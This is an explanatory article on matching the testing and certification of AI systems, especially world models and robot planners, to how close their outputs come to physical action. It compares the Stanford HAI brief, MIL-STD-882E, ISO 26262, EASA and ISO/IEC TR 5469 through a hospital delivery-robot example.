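# Matching the testing of AI systems to their closeness to physical action

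## What does it mean to match testing to closeness to physical action?

Matching testing to closeness to physical action is the AI governance principle that a system should face stricter testing and certification the closer its output comes to a safety-critical physical decision, one that can injure people or wreck property if it goes wrong. An output is closer to action the more directly it becomes a physical event and the less chance anyone has to correct it on the way. For example, a picture on an architect's screen is far from action, while a stream of commands to a motor is about as close as software can get.

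The principle has become topical because of world models, which are AI systems that represent an environment and predict how it changes, often in response to actions. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), makes this principle the core of its proposed safeguards for such systems. The brief sorts world models into renderers, simulators and planners, a scheme from the essay *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), published by the company World Labs. Fei-Fei Li, who heads World Labs, wrote the essay and co-wrote the brief.

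### Renderers, simulators and planners

World Labs starts from a diagram that textbooks have used for decades to explain reinforcement learning, the training of systems by trial and reward. An agent (a person, robot or program) takes an action that changes the state of the world, meaning every object, position, velocity and property at that moment. The agent receives only observations of that state, such as camera pixels or sensor readings, and uses them to choose its next action.

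The formal name for this loop is a partially observable Markov decision process. It contains a transition model, T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that state s becomes s′ after action a, and an observation model, O(o | s′), which gives the probability that the agent then receives observation o. The agent supplies a policy, π, which turns its observations into the next action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) maps each kind of world model to one piece of the loop. A simulator outputs states and approximates T, a renderer outputs observations and approximates O, and a planner outputs actions, which it picks by comparing the futures the other two predict.

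A hospital building a new wing might want a robot to carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. The architects first use a renderer to make a video walk-through of the corridor. Zhang and colleagues, who use nearly the same example, point out that developers optimise renderers for plausibility, so a convincing image may lack stable geometry and need not capture how people or materials would behave in the building. World Labs gives the example of a generated drone shot over a city, in which the buildings look flawless from above but fall apart when someone tries to drive through the streets below. Similarly, a doorway in the hospital video might be 90 centimetres wide in one frame and 80 in the next, which hardly matters if the architects are using the video to choose the colour of the walls.

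The engineers have a harder question to answer. They need to know whether the robot can stop before it hits a bed that rolls out of a side room. For that they need a simulator, which tracks positions, speeds, masses and friction even for objects nobody is looking at. A robot moving at speed v on a floor with friction coefficient μ needs at least v²/(2μg) to brake, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1.5 metres per second, that is about 19 centimetres on a dry floor with a μ of, for example, 0.6, and about 57 centimetres on a wet floor with a μ of 0.2. The two floors can look identical on video, but a simulator with the wrong friction coefficient will give the engineers the wrong braking distance.

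Finally, a planner drives the robot. It takes in camera images and a goal, such as a delivery to the third-floor ward, and outputs wheel speeds many times a second. Robotics papers often call the planner a policy, the π above. If the planner makes a mistake, the robot acts on it directly and could hit a patient in the corridor, unless the hospital has added a safeguard.

Commercial maturity decreases as systems get closer to physical action. The brief and the essay both rate renderers as the most mature of the three and planners as the least, and World Labs describes almost all recent robot demonstrations as short, narrow tasks in constrained laboratories. This has started to change. According to 钛媒体's *世界模型变天了*, a November 2026 article in the Chinese technology press, humanoid robots running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines in Germany and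 Hungary with 96% success. It was a proof of concept, and Google didn't disclose how long the trial ran or how many attempts it included. The principle therefore requires the most testing for the systems with the least public evidence.

Researchers disagree about the scheme and about the term "world model" itself. The survey *World Models* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition, so a video generator may pass as a world model on its image scores even though it cannot predict the effect of an action. The Decoder's *Researchers define what counts as a world model* (2026) reports that a team from Peking University, the video company Kuaishou and other institutions excludes text-to-video systems because they have no feedback loop with the real world. World Labs counts these systems as renderers. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) excludes the planner from the world model, since a world model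 describes rather than chooses.

The reason for keeping planners separate matters more for testing than the dispute over the word. If the hospital robot hits a bed, it may have predicted the wrong stopping distance, or it may have predicted correctly and taken the risk because its designers rewarded speed. A trial of the whole robot would show the same collision either way, so the engineers need separate tests of prediction and choice to know what to repair. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) makes a more serious complaint, that the taxonomy sorts systems by what they output and leaves out a model's ability to detect its own errors. Two simulators can fall into the same category even though only one of them warns the engineers when they ask about a floor unlike any in its data.

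### The principle and its three standards

Zhang and colleagues want governance to grow more stringent as a system approaches "safety-critical simulation or real-world action". A simulator moves nothing, but it belongs near the strict end if the hospital relies on it to decide that the robot may travel at 1.5 metres per second among patients. Russell Wald, HAI's executive director, restated the idea in a Stanford HAI interview, *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), calling for more rigorous evaluation the nearer a system gets to safety-critical decisions or physical action.

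Three standards show how the brief's authors would apply it:

- People can judge a renderer for concept art by how convincing its images look.
- A simulator for infrastructure planning has to get its geometry and physics right.
- A planner inside a robot needs repeated tests across varied, real-world conditions.

In the hospital example, it is enough for the architects to judge the walk-through by eye. For the simulator, someone has to measure the corridor and compare simulated stops with real ones. The robot has to make the delivery repeatedly, at noon and at night, on wet floors and during visiting hours. These tests differ in kind as well as amount, since showing the video to more people would not establish the value of μ. Zhang and colleagues ask evaluators to give more weight to physical validity, robustness and transfer beyond the test setting as systems approach real action. They do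 not specify a number of trials or a tolerance for the geometry. They consider a rigid rulebook premature and offer their framework as guidance.

A product's label does not settle which standard applies, either. The brief lists World Labs' product Marble among the renderers. World Labs presents Marble as its first move into simulation, because it outputs the visual scene along with collision meshes, which are surfaces a physics engine can use in its calculations. Zhang and colleagues warn that the categories are blurring, and for this sort of reason they want safeguards to depend on how a system is deployed.

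Marble is also a reason to look at the interests behind the brief. Li is the co-founder and chief executive of World Labs and is on partial leave from Stanford. HAI has received money from several companies that the brief mentions, including Nvidia and Google. The brief discloses these ties and includes HAI's assurance that no outside entity determines its findings and that the authors kept full editorial control. The interests bear on the content. Li's essay ranks simulation, the field her company is entering, as the most consequential of the three functions, and the brief recommends public money for simulation environments. The heaviest field testing would fall on planners, and neither of the World Labs products named in the essay is a planner.

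Safety engineers applied this principle long before the HAI brief appeared, grading software by its control over dangerous hardware. In AI policy, *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) asks national bodies to require safety evaluations and certification before AI systems with physical bodies go into public use, with categories of requirements that depend on risk. It gives the example of a children's toy and an autonomous limousine, which should face different tests and thresholds. Researchers who work on AI agents that act through software have similarly called for release criteria that become stricter with an agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its domain and the range of its capabilities. These proposals tie requirements to risk in a broad sense, and closeness to physical action is only one part of that risk.

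### Verification, validation and the terms around them

Engineers distinguish between several activities that "testing" covers. Verification checks that a system matches its specification. Validation checks that the system is fit for its intended use in the real world. Suppose the hospital's specification requires the robot to stop within 50 centimetres from full speed. On the supplier's dry test floor it stops in 30, so it passes verification. In the hospital corridor, just after the cleaners have passed, it needs at least 57, so it fails validation even though the supplier built exactly what the specification described.

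One remedy is to restrict the conditions in which the robot runs. Its operating domain is the set of conditions, such as places, weather and speeds, in which it is approved to work, and the hospital could limit that to dry floors or to half the speed. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, about 14 centimetres on the wet floor. Perlo and colleagues observe that cars have a convenient boundary because they mostly stay on roads, whereas future robots may enter homes, shops and schools. They suggest that every such system carry a "model card", a document describing its training, intended domains and safety measures, and that lawmakers could then confine the system to those domains.

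Certification is a formal finding, by a regulator or an authorised third party, that a system meets set requirements for a stated use. The certifier may ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for that use. For the delivery robot, the top claim might be that it will not seriously injure anyone in these corridors at this speed. That claim would rest on narrower ones: that the robot detects people, can stop in the distance it has, and halts if a camera fails. Each needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can challenge the argument at whichever point looks weakest.

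### Why rules for content and permission leave a gap

Zhang and colleagues observe that the governance of large general-purpose models has often focused on content, or what a system generates, while the governance of AI agents focuses on authority, or which actions a system may take and under whose oversight. World models add a third concern, the validity of the learned environment.

The hospital could comply fully with both older kinds of rule without discovering that the simulator's floor has too much grip. A content rule might require a label on the walk-through video to show that a machine made it. A permission rule might keep the robot out of operating theatres and require a nurse's approval before it enters a patient's room. According to the brief, a simulator error like this spreads to every system that learns in the flawed environment and to every certification or decision that relies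 on it, and the damage is worst when developers train and test a system in the same flawed model.

Hand-written simulators can also have the wrong friction, but an engineer can open a file and check the coefficient. A learned simulator takes its behaviour from data and may contain no such number to inspect. Engineers then have to validate it by comparing its predictions with measurements, so the quality of the available tests is decisive.

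### The missing benchmark

By that measure, the field is poorly equipped. Zhang and colleagues survey seven benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The earlier VBench scores generated video for visual quality, fit to the prompt and smoothness over time, but doesn't check whether the scene obeys physical laws. Newer benchmarks come closer to testing physical understanding. VideoPhy and PhyGenBench test physical common sense in video, WorldScore covers control and dynamics as well as quality, and WorldModelBench judges video generators as world models. WorldArena also assesses how useful a model is for training and testing robots, and LIBERO measures how well robots complete simulated handling tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of these benchmarks gives policymakers an adequate basis for assessing a world model for safety-critical deployment. Leading models still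 fail to maintain basic physical consistency, and a model can score well despite weak physical reasoning. Li adds in the Stanford HAI interview that leading models now score almost perfectly on simulated tasks while their real-world reliability remains limited, so those tests no longer separate good systems from mediocre ones.

The authors base this judgement on a reading of the field, not an experiment, and they name no threshold at which a benchmark would become adequate. Later evidence supports their judgement. In November 2026 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released REAL, an evaluation of physical AI with 158 indicators in five areas. 钛媒体 reports that the best of 16 world models, the closed-source Kling 4.0, scored 53.32 points; closed models averaged 48.7 and open ones 30.3. Baidu proposed five criteria in the same month, including physical accuracy and persistence over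 long runs, but the only evidence that Baidu's system meets them comes from Baidu. 钛媒体 concludes that there is still no commonly accepted standard for validation and no agreed pass mark for claims of physical accuracy.

In the interim, Zhang and colleagues want the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop shared evaluation methods and each sector's agencies to define the relevant operating conditions. Until those methods mature, they want existing physical-safety regimes to keep requiring rigorous field tests, no matter how well a system has performed in simulation.

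## How do safety standards grade software by its control over hardware?

The HAI brief leaves open how much testing each kind of system should face, but military engineers already have a working answer for ordinary software. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out how defence programmes find and reduce hazards in weapons, vehicles and other equipment. Engineers who apply it grade each software function by how much harm its failure could cause and how much control it has over hardware. Control over hardware is nearly the same as closeness to action. Together, the two grades determine the minimum analysis and testing.

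### Why control stands in for probability

For a mechanical part, engineers rate risk by combining a hazard's severity with its probability. Suppose the maker of the brake on the hospital's delivery robot has sold enough brakes to know that about one in 10,000 fails dangerously during its life. Under the standard's example thresholds, that hazard is "remote" (between one in a thousand and one in a million), and a remote hazard that could kill carries a Serious risk. If fewer than one in a million brakes failed this way, the hazard would be "improbable" and the risk would drop to Medium.

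Engineers cannot treat software this way. According to the standard, the chance that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine, and engineers cannot estimate it from historical data because most software is specific to one application. Brake pads wear at a rate that a test bench can measure, but a software flaw has no effect until the program receives a particular input, and then any copy that receives it fails in the same way. The failure rate therefore depends on how often the robot encounters that input in the hospital's corridors, which nobody knows before it has run there.

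The standard therefore uses the software's degree of control instead of probability. The resulting grade determines how closely the programme has to examine the software. It is explicitly not an assessment of risk, and software with the strictest grade may be sound.

### Severity, control and the matrix

The worst credible result of a failure puts it into one of four severity categories:

- Catastrophic: a death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant damage to the environment, or a loss of at least $10 million.
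- Critical: permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- Marginal: an injury or illness that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible: an injury or illness that costs no working day, minimal environmental damage, or a loss below $100,000.

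Engineers then place the software in one of five control categories. They look up the category and severity in a table to find the software criticality index, which runs from 1 (strictest) to 5.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no possibility of safe detection and intervention before an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
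| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act; or shows information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another device must complete, or informs critical decisions; either way, independent protections cover each hazardous condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
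| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls safety-significant hardware nor supplies safety-significant information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index carries a level of rigour, meaning a minimum set of tasks:

- Index 1: analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety-specific testing.
- Index 2: analyse the requirements, architecture and design, with the same in-depth testing.
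- Index 3: analyse the requirements and architecture, with the same in-depth testing.
- Index 4: carry out safety-specific testing.
- Index 5: do nothing further, once safety engineers have confirmed that the software does not affect safety.

Indices 1, 2 and 3 all call for the same kind of testing. Index 2 adds inspection of the design, and index 1, the strictest, also adds inspection of the code. The standard does not set a number of test runs for any index, although an optional appendix suggests kinds of test, such as feeding the software out-of-range inputs. MIL-STD-882E is thus more exact than the HAI brief about which documents engineers must examine, but not about how many times a robot must make its delivery in testing.

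Greater severity can also offset a lower level of control. Software that only informs a decision where a death is possible gets index 3, the same as software with sole control over something that could at worst make a person miss a few days of work.

A programme can sometimes continue without completing the tasks. If index 1 work is missing, the programme must record a High contribution to the system's risk, and its manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting that risk. Missing work at indices 2, 3 and 4 counts as a Serious, Medium and Low contribution, respectively. A user representative must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk.

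### A worked example: one collision-avoidance model

Suppose the hospital graded its robot by this standard. Fully loaded with medicines, the robot weighs 200 kilograms and could kill a frail patient, so a failure of its collision-avoidance model counts as catastrophic. If the model alone controls the wheels and nothing can catch a mistake in time, the model belongs in control category 1 and gets index 1.

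The hospital then adds a laser scanner with its own circuit, which applies the brakes when anything comes too near. Whether this changes the model's category depends on whether the scanner can respond in time. The robot needs 57 centimetres to stop from full speed on the wet floor, so a scanner that detects a bed at two metres has a little under a second to respond. That is ample for an electronic circuit, and the model moves to category 2. A cheaper scanner with a range of 60 centimetres would have about two hundredths of a second. If that is too short, the model stays in category 1. The index is 1 in either case because a life is at stake.

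Next, the hospital stops letting the model move the robot on its own. The model proposes each movement, an attendant presses a button to complete the command, and independent sensors guard against each hazard the engineers have identified. The model is now in category 3 and gets index 2. The button alone would not put it in category 3, because the definition also requires redundant protection, which the sensors provide.

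In the last version, a person drives the robot, and the model only shows which corridors are busy so that the driver can choose a route. Nobody has to act on the display to avoid a collision, so the model falls into category 4 and gets index 3. If the display instead flashed a warning that required the driver to brake at once, the model would fall into category 2, because a late or missing warning would let the collision happen. Its index would then be 1, the same as for a model that drives the robot by itself.

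If the robot were lighter, and the worst it could do were to break a patient's hip and leave a permanent limp, the severity would be critical, because that is a permanent partial disability. The same four arrangements would then get 1, 2, 3 and 4, instead of the 1, 1, 2 and 3 they got with the heavy robot.

Adding the scanner, an independent mechanism with time to act, lowers the light robot's index to 2 and removes the code analysis. The heavy robot's index stays at 1, so engineers still have to analyze its code. The heavy robot also stays one index stricter at each lower level of software control. The two robots have the same index only when the software has sole control, because no index is stricter than 1. The standard gives no reason for this pattern. It may be meant to stop engineers from relying on a backup device instead of examining the code when a life depends on both.

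The optional appendix gives another measure of closeness, used after testing finds a defect. Engineers count the independent interlocks (devices that block a dangerous command) that remain between the defect and a catastrophic or critical accident. The risk is High with none left, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three. A human action counts the same as a device, although people and devices fail in different ways.

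### The standard's status in 2026

The standard's first edition dates from 1969, and no new edition has replaced MIL-STD-882E. The Pentagon issued Change 1 to it in September 2023. In the Pentagon briefing slides *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) connect that change to the department's action plan on civilian harm and report that a technical group has identified 62 gaps in the standard. The parent working group can recommend a revision, to be called 882F, or propose that the department cancel the standard and adopt a civilian one. As of June 2026, GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), still listed Change 1 as the active version, and a supplement that the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued in May still refers to Change 1.

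### Why the tasks fit learned models poorly

Index 1 rests on the assumption that examining the code shows how the software behaves, which is reasonable for conventional software. The robot's program might contain the rule "if an obstacle is within two metres and the speed is above half a metre per second, brake". An engineer can read the rule and ask whether two metres is enough. A common check on such rules, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough here. The robot should brake when both conditions hold, and this rule should not make it brake when only the first or only the second holds.

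A neural network contains no such rule. Its program is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, and its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers (often millions of them) set by training. A single photograph of an empty corridor could run every line of that loop, so a coverage tool might report 100% before anyone has tested the model on an image of a bed. Testing every possible input is also impossible in practice. A greyscale image only 100 pixels square, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

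In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, US Navy engineers Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) conclude that a programme probably could not complete the matrix's index 1 tasks for a learned function that could cause a catastrophic accident. Until better analysis methods exist, they recommend making the AI less critical to safety by reducing either the severity of a possible accident or the software's degree of control. For potentially lethal functions, they recommend aiming for category 3. They concede that this is harder for AI than for other software, because the AI is often the only part of the system that analyses the data and makes decisions.

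The advice was developed using an invented system in which two robots carry hazardous packages to a single recipient. Satellite navigation guides each robot for most of the way. An image-recognition network takes over for the final approach, where it has to avoid obstacles and find the right person among passers-by who may look very similar. Delivery to the wrong person counts as catastrophic, so the network has control during the stretch where a mistake could be fatal. The design draws on real naval research, but nobody built or fielded this system, and the exercise cannot show how often a network would choose the wrong person.

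Their remedy is also only partial. Moving a lethal function from category 2 to category 3 changes its index from 1 to 2, which removes the code analysis but keeps the analysis of architecture and design. According to Nagy and Sivapragasam, one of the open questions at the Navy's ordnance safety office is what such analysis could mean for a neural network that its own developer barely understands. Only the testing requirement carries over to learned models without much difficulty.

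A programme could still field a learned model that nobody could inspect, with sole control over something lethal, if a senior official formally accepted the High risk.

### What defence guidance offers instead

One response is to scrutinize the data instead of the code. *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022) proposes that contractors deliver an AI Development Plan with their software. The proposal grew out of the same two-robot project, which produced questions for five stages of the work: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, coding and testing. Developers would have to explain why conventional code could not do the job and why the function needs its level of autonomy rather than a lower one.

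Nagy considers training data the weakest point of any AI purchase. The plan includes questions about where the data came from, how well they represent the conditions of use, and whether an independent party will review them. Synthetic data get special attention because a simulation may leave out realistic background noise. In the hospital, reviewing the training images could reveal a gap that reading the code could not, such as having almost no images of a bed from the foot end, the view the robot will have when a bed rolls out of a side room.

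The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers military systems that act physically on their own. It excludes decision aids that do not, even though MIL-STD-882E can put a warning display at index 1. According to the guidebook, direct evaluation of a learned component's internal algorithm can be impossible. Testers can only measure statistically, through extensive testing, whether the training data represented the task and whether the developers chose a suitable model. Its example is a vision system that has learned to stop a vehicle at a certain shade of red, whatever the shape of the sign. Such a system would pass any test that used only ordinary stop signs.

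The guidebook lists ten methods for these black-box components. In adversarial testing, testers try to provoke mistakes, while automated outlier and boundary searches look for conditions in which behaviour suddenly changes. Runtime assurance monitors the system during operation and can intervene, and post-acceptance testing continues after delivery. The list also includes assurance cases, which are similar to safety cases. The guidebook does not specify which methods each criticality index requires, so they lack the grading that made the earlier matrix useful.

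Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a framework for defence AI built on claims, like a safety case. This suits a neural network well, because a thousand recorded stops in front of real beds can support a claim that a code review cannot. The drawback is that the framework sets no fixed minimum. MIL-STD-882E assigns the same tasks to every index 1 function, whereas a claims-based review is only as demanding as the people who decide whether the evidence is enough.

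### How other schemes measure closeness

Civilian standards bodies and regulators grade closeness as well, but they measure different things.

| Scheme | What the grade depends on | Classes | Effect on testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, road vehicles | Severity, exposure and controllability | Ordinary quality management, then A to D | More demanding test methods and more independent review towards D |
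| EASA AI levels, aviation | How a person and the AI share authority | 1A, 1B, 2A, 2B, 3A, 3B | Assurance objectives vary with the level and with the function's criticality |
| US nuclear regulator's autonomy levels | Whether a person or a machine decides | 0 to 4 | No set tasks; higher levels may bring closer scrutiny |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, safety-related systems generally | The AI's role in the safety function, and how well existing standards fit the technology | Usage levels A1, A2, B1, B2, C, D; technology classes I to III | Existing standards where they fit, special acceptance criteria where they do not |

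ISO 26262 (current edition 2018) is the standard most similar to the military matrix. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). Exposure is how often a vehicle is in a situation where the failure would matter. Controllability is how easily the driver or other people on the road can avoid the harm once the failure has happened. At C1 at least 99% of them can avoid it, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer than 90%.

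The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D. If none of the ratings is zero, adding them reproduces the standard's table: 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Suppose a steering assistant could pull a car out of its lane on everyday roads, with possible deaths (S3) and constant exposure (E4). If almost every driver could correct the steering (C1), the total is 8 and the level is B. If fewer than 90% could (C3), the total is 10 and the level is D. At D, the standard highly recommends the same modified condition/decision coverage that provides no information about a neural network.

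MIL-STD-882E grades software by what it is able to do, whereas ISO 26262 grades how well people can still respond after it goes wrong. A driverless taxi may have the same authority over the steering wheel as the assistant, but its controllability will usually be worse because it has no driver to correct it. ISO 26262 also allows a lower grade when the situation is rare, but the military matrix for software does not. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) finds no direct alignment between the two standards' risk levels, so a steering unit rated level C for a car has no ready-made MIL-STD-882E index for an army truck. ISO added a companion specification for AI components in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024.

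The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI systems by the relationship between the person and the AI. Level 1 systems assist pilots by improving what they perceive (1A) or helping them choose an action (1B). At level 2, the pilot and the AI work as a team, and the AI either carries out tasks under the pilot's direction (2A) or shares in the decisions (2B). Level 3 systems decide and act themselves, and a human can override them at 3A but not at 3B. EASA's March 2024 concept paper provides guidance for levels 1 and 2. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on turning such guidance into formal specifications.

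These levels leave out severity because a system's level does not determine how much harm it can do. A level 1B system that recommends the wrong altitude could bring down an airliner, while a level 3 system might only adjust the cabin lights. EASA therefore considers the criticality of the function separately when it decides which objectives apply. The military matrix combines both scales in one table, whereas applicants under the aviation scheme look up each in turn.

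The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 contains only a notional scale. At level 0 a plant uses no AI. At level 1 a machine offers insight that does not affect plant safety or control. At level 2 it makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets them and carries them out. At level 3 the machine decides and operates under human supervision, and at level 4 it does so without supervision. Under the plan, higher levels may require greater regulatory scrutiny, but the plan does not list the analyses or tests each level needs, so an operator can use the scale to describe a proposal to the regulator but not yet to plan a test programme.

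Of the four schemes, only ISO/IEC TR 5469 also grades the technology itself. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an identical national edition. The report's usage levels reflect the AI's final impact on the system. At A1, the AI is part of a safety-related system and can make automated decisions about the system's function. At A2, it is part of the system but cannot make such decisions, for example because it only runs diagnostics. B1 and B2 are the equivalent levels for AI that engineers use as a development tool. At C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At D, the designers have separated the AI from the safety function well enough to prevent any such effect.

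Suppose a learned planner drives the hospital's robot, and a conventional scanner circuit is solely responsible for preventing collisions. The planner moves 200 kilograms of machinery, yet it may reach only usage level C because it is not part of the safety function. It can still do harm indirectly, for instance by driving so badly that the scanner has to intervene fifty times a day. MIL-STD-882E would put the same planner in category 2 and, because a death is possible, at index 1. Which treatment is wiser depends on how far the hospital can trust the scanner.

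The technology classes describe how well existing safety standards apply to a technology. The standards fit class I fully. They do not fully fit class II, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and methods to achieve them, which they cannot do for class III. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition attributes the difference to how well scientists understand the relationship between a system's inputs and outputs. If they already understand it, a model can be transparent and complete enough for engineers to show that it meets safety requirements. This is hard to show without that understanding. A model of braking distance that uses the friction coefficient μ is an easy case, while a network that classifies a shape from pixels as a patient or a laundry cart is much closer to the hard case.

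Where engineers cannot show compliance directly, the report offers a "three-stage realization principle". It divides the AI's work into acquiring data, deriving knowledge from them, and producing outputs. Engineers set acceptance criteria for each stage. The hospital could require a minimum variety of beds, wheelchairs and wet floors in the data, a measured detection rate from the trained model, and a limit on the speeds the finished system may command. The report also warns about models that keep learning in use, because their behaviour gradually departs from that of the version engineers tested.

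TR 5469 is still only guidance, with no mandatory requirements, as the testing company Nemko points out. The original edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), was still current in August 2026. Its planned successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will set requirements. These will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI that engineers use to design or verify safety functions, according to the project entry for Part 1, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, will contain worked examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

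## Is closeness to action a good measure of risk?

Engineers who grade software by its control over hardware assume that software with more control needs more testing. This assumption is easier to defend when they compare two versions of the same hospital robot, one with an attendant's button and one without, than when they compare a robot arm with a program that advises a fire chief. The program may endanger more people than the arm even though it moves nothing.

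### The case for closeness

People have little time to correct an error made close to physical action. At full speed the hospital's delivery robot covers 75 centimetres in half a second, and a nurse who sees it turn the wrong way may need that long to reach the stop button. An architect who draws a door in the wrong place has months to correct the drawing before anyone builds the wall.

In those months, more people also get a chance to notice the mistake. Suppose the architect's partner, the builder and the fire inspector would each miss the misplaced door one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). A wrong wheel command may get no review. The architect's advantage shrinks if all three reviewers look at the same flawed video, because they will then tend to miss the door together.

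Closeness can also be assessed before anything has gone wrong. On the day of installation, an engineer can check the wiring and software permissions to see whether a model can move a motor. A failure rate takes much longer to establish. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest that when nobody has yet estimated a general-purpose AI model's risk, evaluators choose tests using early indicators, including the nature and scale of the model's deployment.

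It is also easier for a company to manipulate an estimated probability than to hide a cable between a model and a motor. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and it leaves much of the assessment to the companies that build or use the systems. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that a company could treat any harm it has never observed as having a probability of zero, which gives it a reason to collect as little data as possible. They call such tactics "risk hacking".

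### A rough calculation of expected harm

Closeness covers only part of what makes a system dangerous. A simple estimate multiplies four numbers:

expected harm = chance of an error × chance that the error reaches action × people exposed × harm per person exposed

In one invented case, a robot arm makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours. Nothing can stop its commands, so every error becomes a movement. One worker stands nearby, and 1 error in 100 injures that worker. In another invented case, an evacuation model predicts which roads will stay open during a wildfire, and it is wrong once in 100 uses. The incident commander follows half of the wrong predictions, each time sending 500 people down a dangerous road, where 1% of them get hurt.

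| | Robot arm (invented) | Evacuation model (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 0.001 an hour | 0.01 a use |
| Chance that the error reaches action | 1 | 0.5 |
| People exposed | 1 | 500 |
| Injuries per person exposed | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expected injuries | 0.00001 an hour | 0.025 a use |

The first result is per hour of the arm's work and the second is per use of the evacuation model, so the second being 2,500 times larger doesn't by itself make the model more dangerous. The two systems cause equal expected harm if officials use the model once for every 2,500 hours that the arm works. An arm on a single shift works about 2,000 hours a year, so using the model once every 15 months would cause as much expected harm as one arm. A manufacturer with 1,000 such arms should expect about 20 injuries a year, and officials would have to use the model 800 times a year to cause as much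 harm.

Closeness mostly affects the number in the second row, which cannot exceed 1. If the fire service let the model issue evacuation orders directly, the expected harm would only double, whereas the number of people exposed could grow from the residents of a street to those of a city. Closeness makes more difference at the low end of the scale, where a barrier that stops 999 out of 1,000 errors cuts the expected harm a thousandfold. It is therefore a good way to identify systems whose mistakes rarely reach anyone, but a much worse way to rank systems that people usually obey.

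The other rows can vary enormously between systems that are equally close to action. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, open-source software designed to drive a car without human supervision in approved conditions. They ran it in simulation and on a University of Michigan test track. It showed only 6 of the 14 driving competencies tested and crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. Waymo's robotaxis also steer and brake without a driver, and they crash less often than people do. The two systems' crash rates can't be compared exactly because the tests and the definitions of a crash differ, but a grade based on closeness would be the same for both.

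A defender of the principle can reasonably answer that the grade sets how much evidence is needed, and evaluators then use that evidence to tell good systems from bad ones. Liu and colleagues' results came from the kind of testing that a strict grade would require.

The calculation has its own weaknesses. It requires the chance that the commander follows the model when it is wrong, which may differ from how often he follows it overall. He might reject a prediction that a lake will burn but accept a plausible mistake about a road. The result also depends on which event an analyst chooses to measure. The chance that one arm injures someone in the next hour is 1 in 100,000, but an injury somewhere among the 1,000 arms this year is almost certain. Gasiola and colleagues show how a company could use this ambiguity to make the same AI system look harmless by counting harm per interaction, or dangerous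 by counting harm per year.

Averages also hide how harm is distributed. The arm injures one person at a time, while a wrong evacuation that goes ahead hurts about five people at once. If a disaster were much larger but rarer, the average could still be small enough for a regulator to classify the system as minimal risk. Gasiola and colleagues call this a blind spot of expected risk.

### Four objections

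A simulator can be far from any motor and still affect thousands of them. Suppose the manufacturer trains the controllers of all 1,000 arms in one simulator, and a flaw in its physics doubles their error rate. The flaw would cause about 20 extra injuries a year. The principle in the Stanford HAI brief accounts for this because it also covers safety-critical simulation, but that adds a criterion other than closeness. The simulator deserves strict testing because so many machines depend on it, and an evaluator can discover that only by counting them.

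Advice can also matter as much as control. In their brief, Zhang and colleagues describe an incident commander who has to decide which evacuation routes are still passable while conditions change faster than analysts can follow. They propose a world model that combines the forecasts for roads, hospitals and the power grid. The commander could overrule it but might have no other way to check a road in time. Closeness depends partly on whether someone has a chance to correct the system, so urgent advice counts as close to action, as it does in the military matrix.

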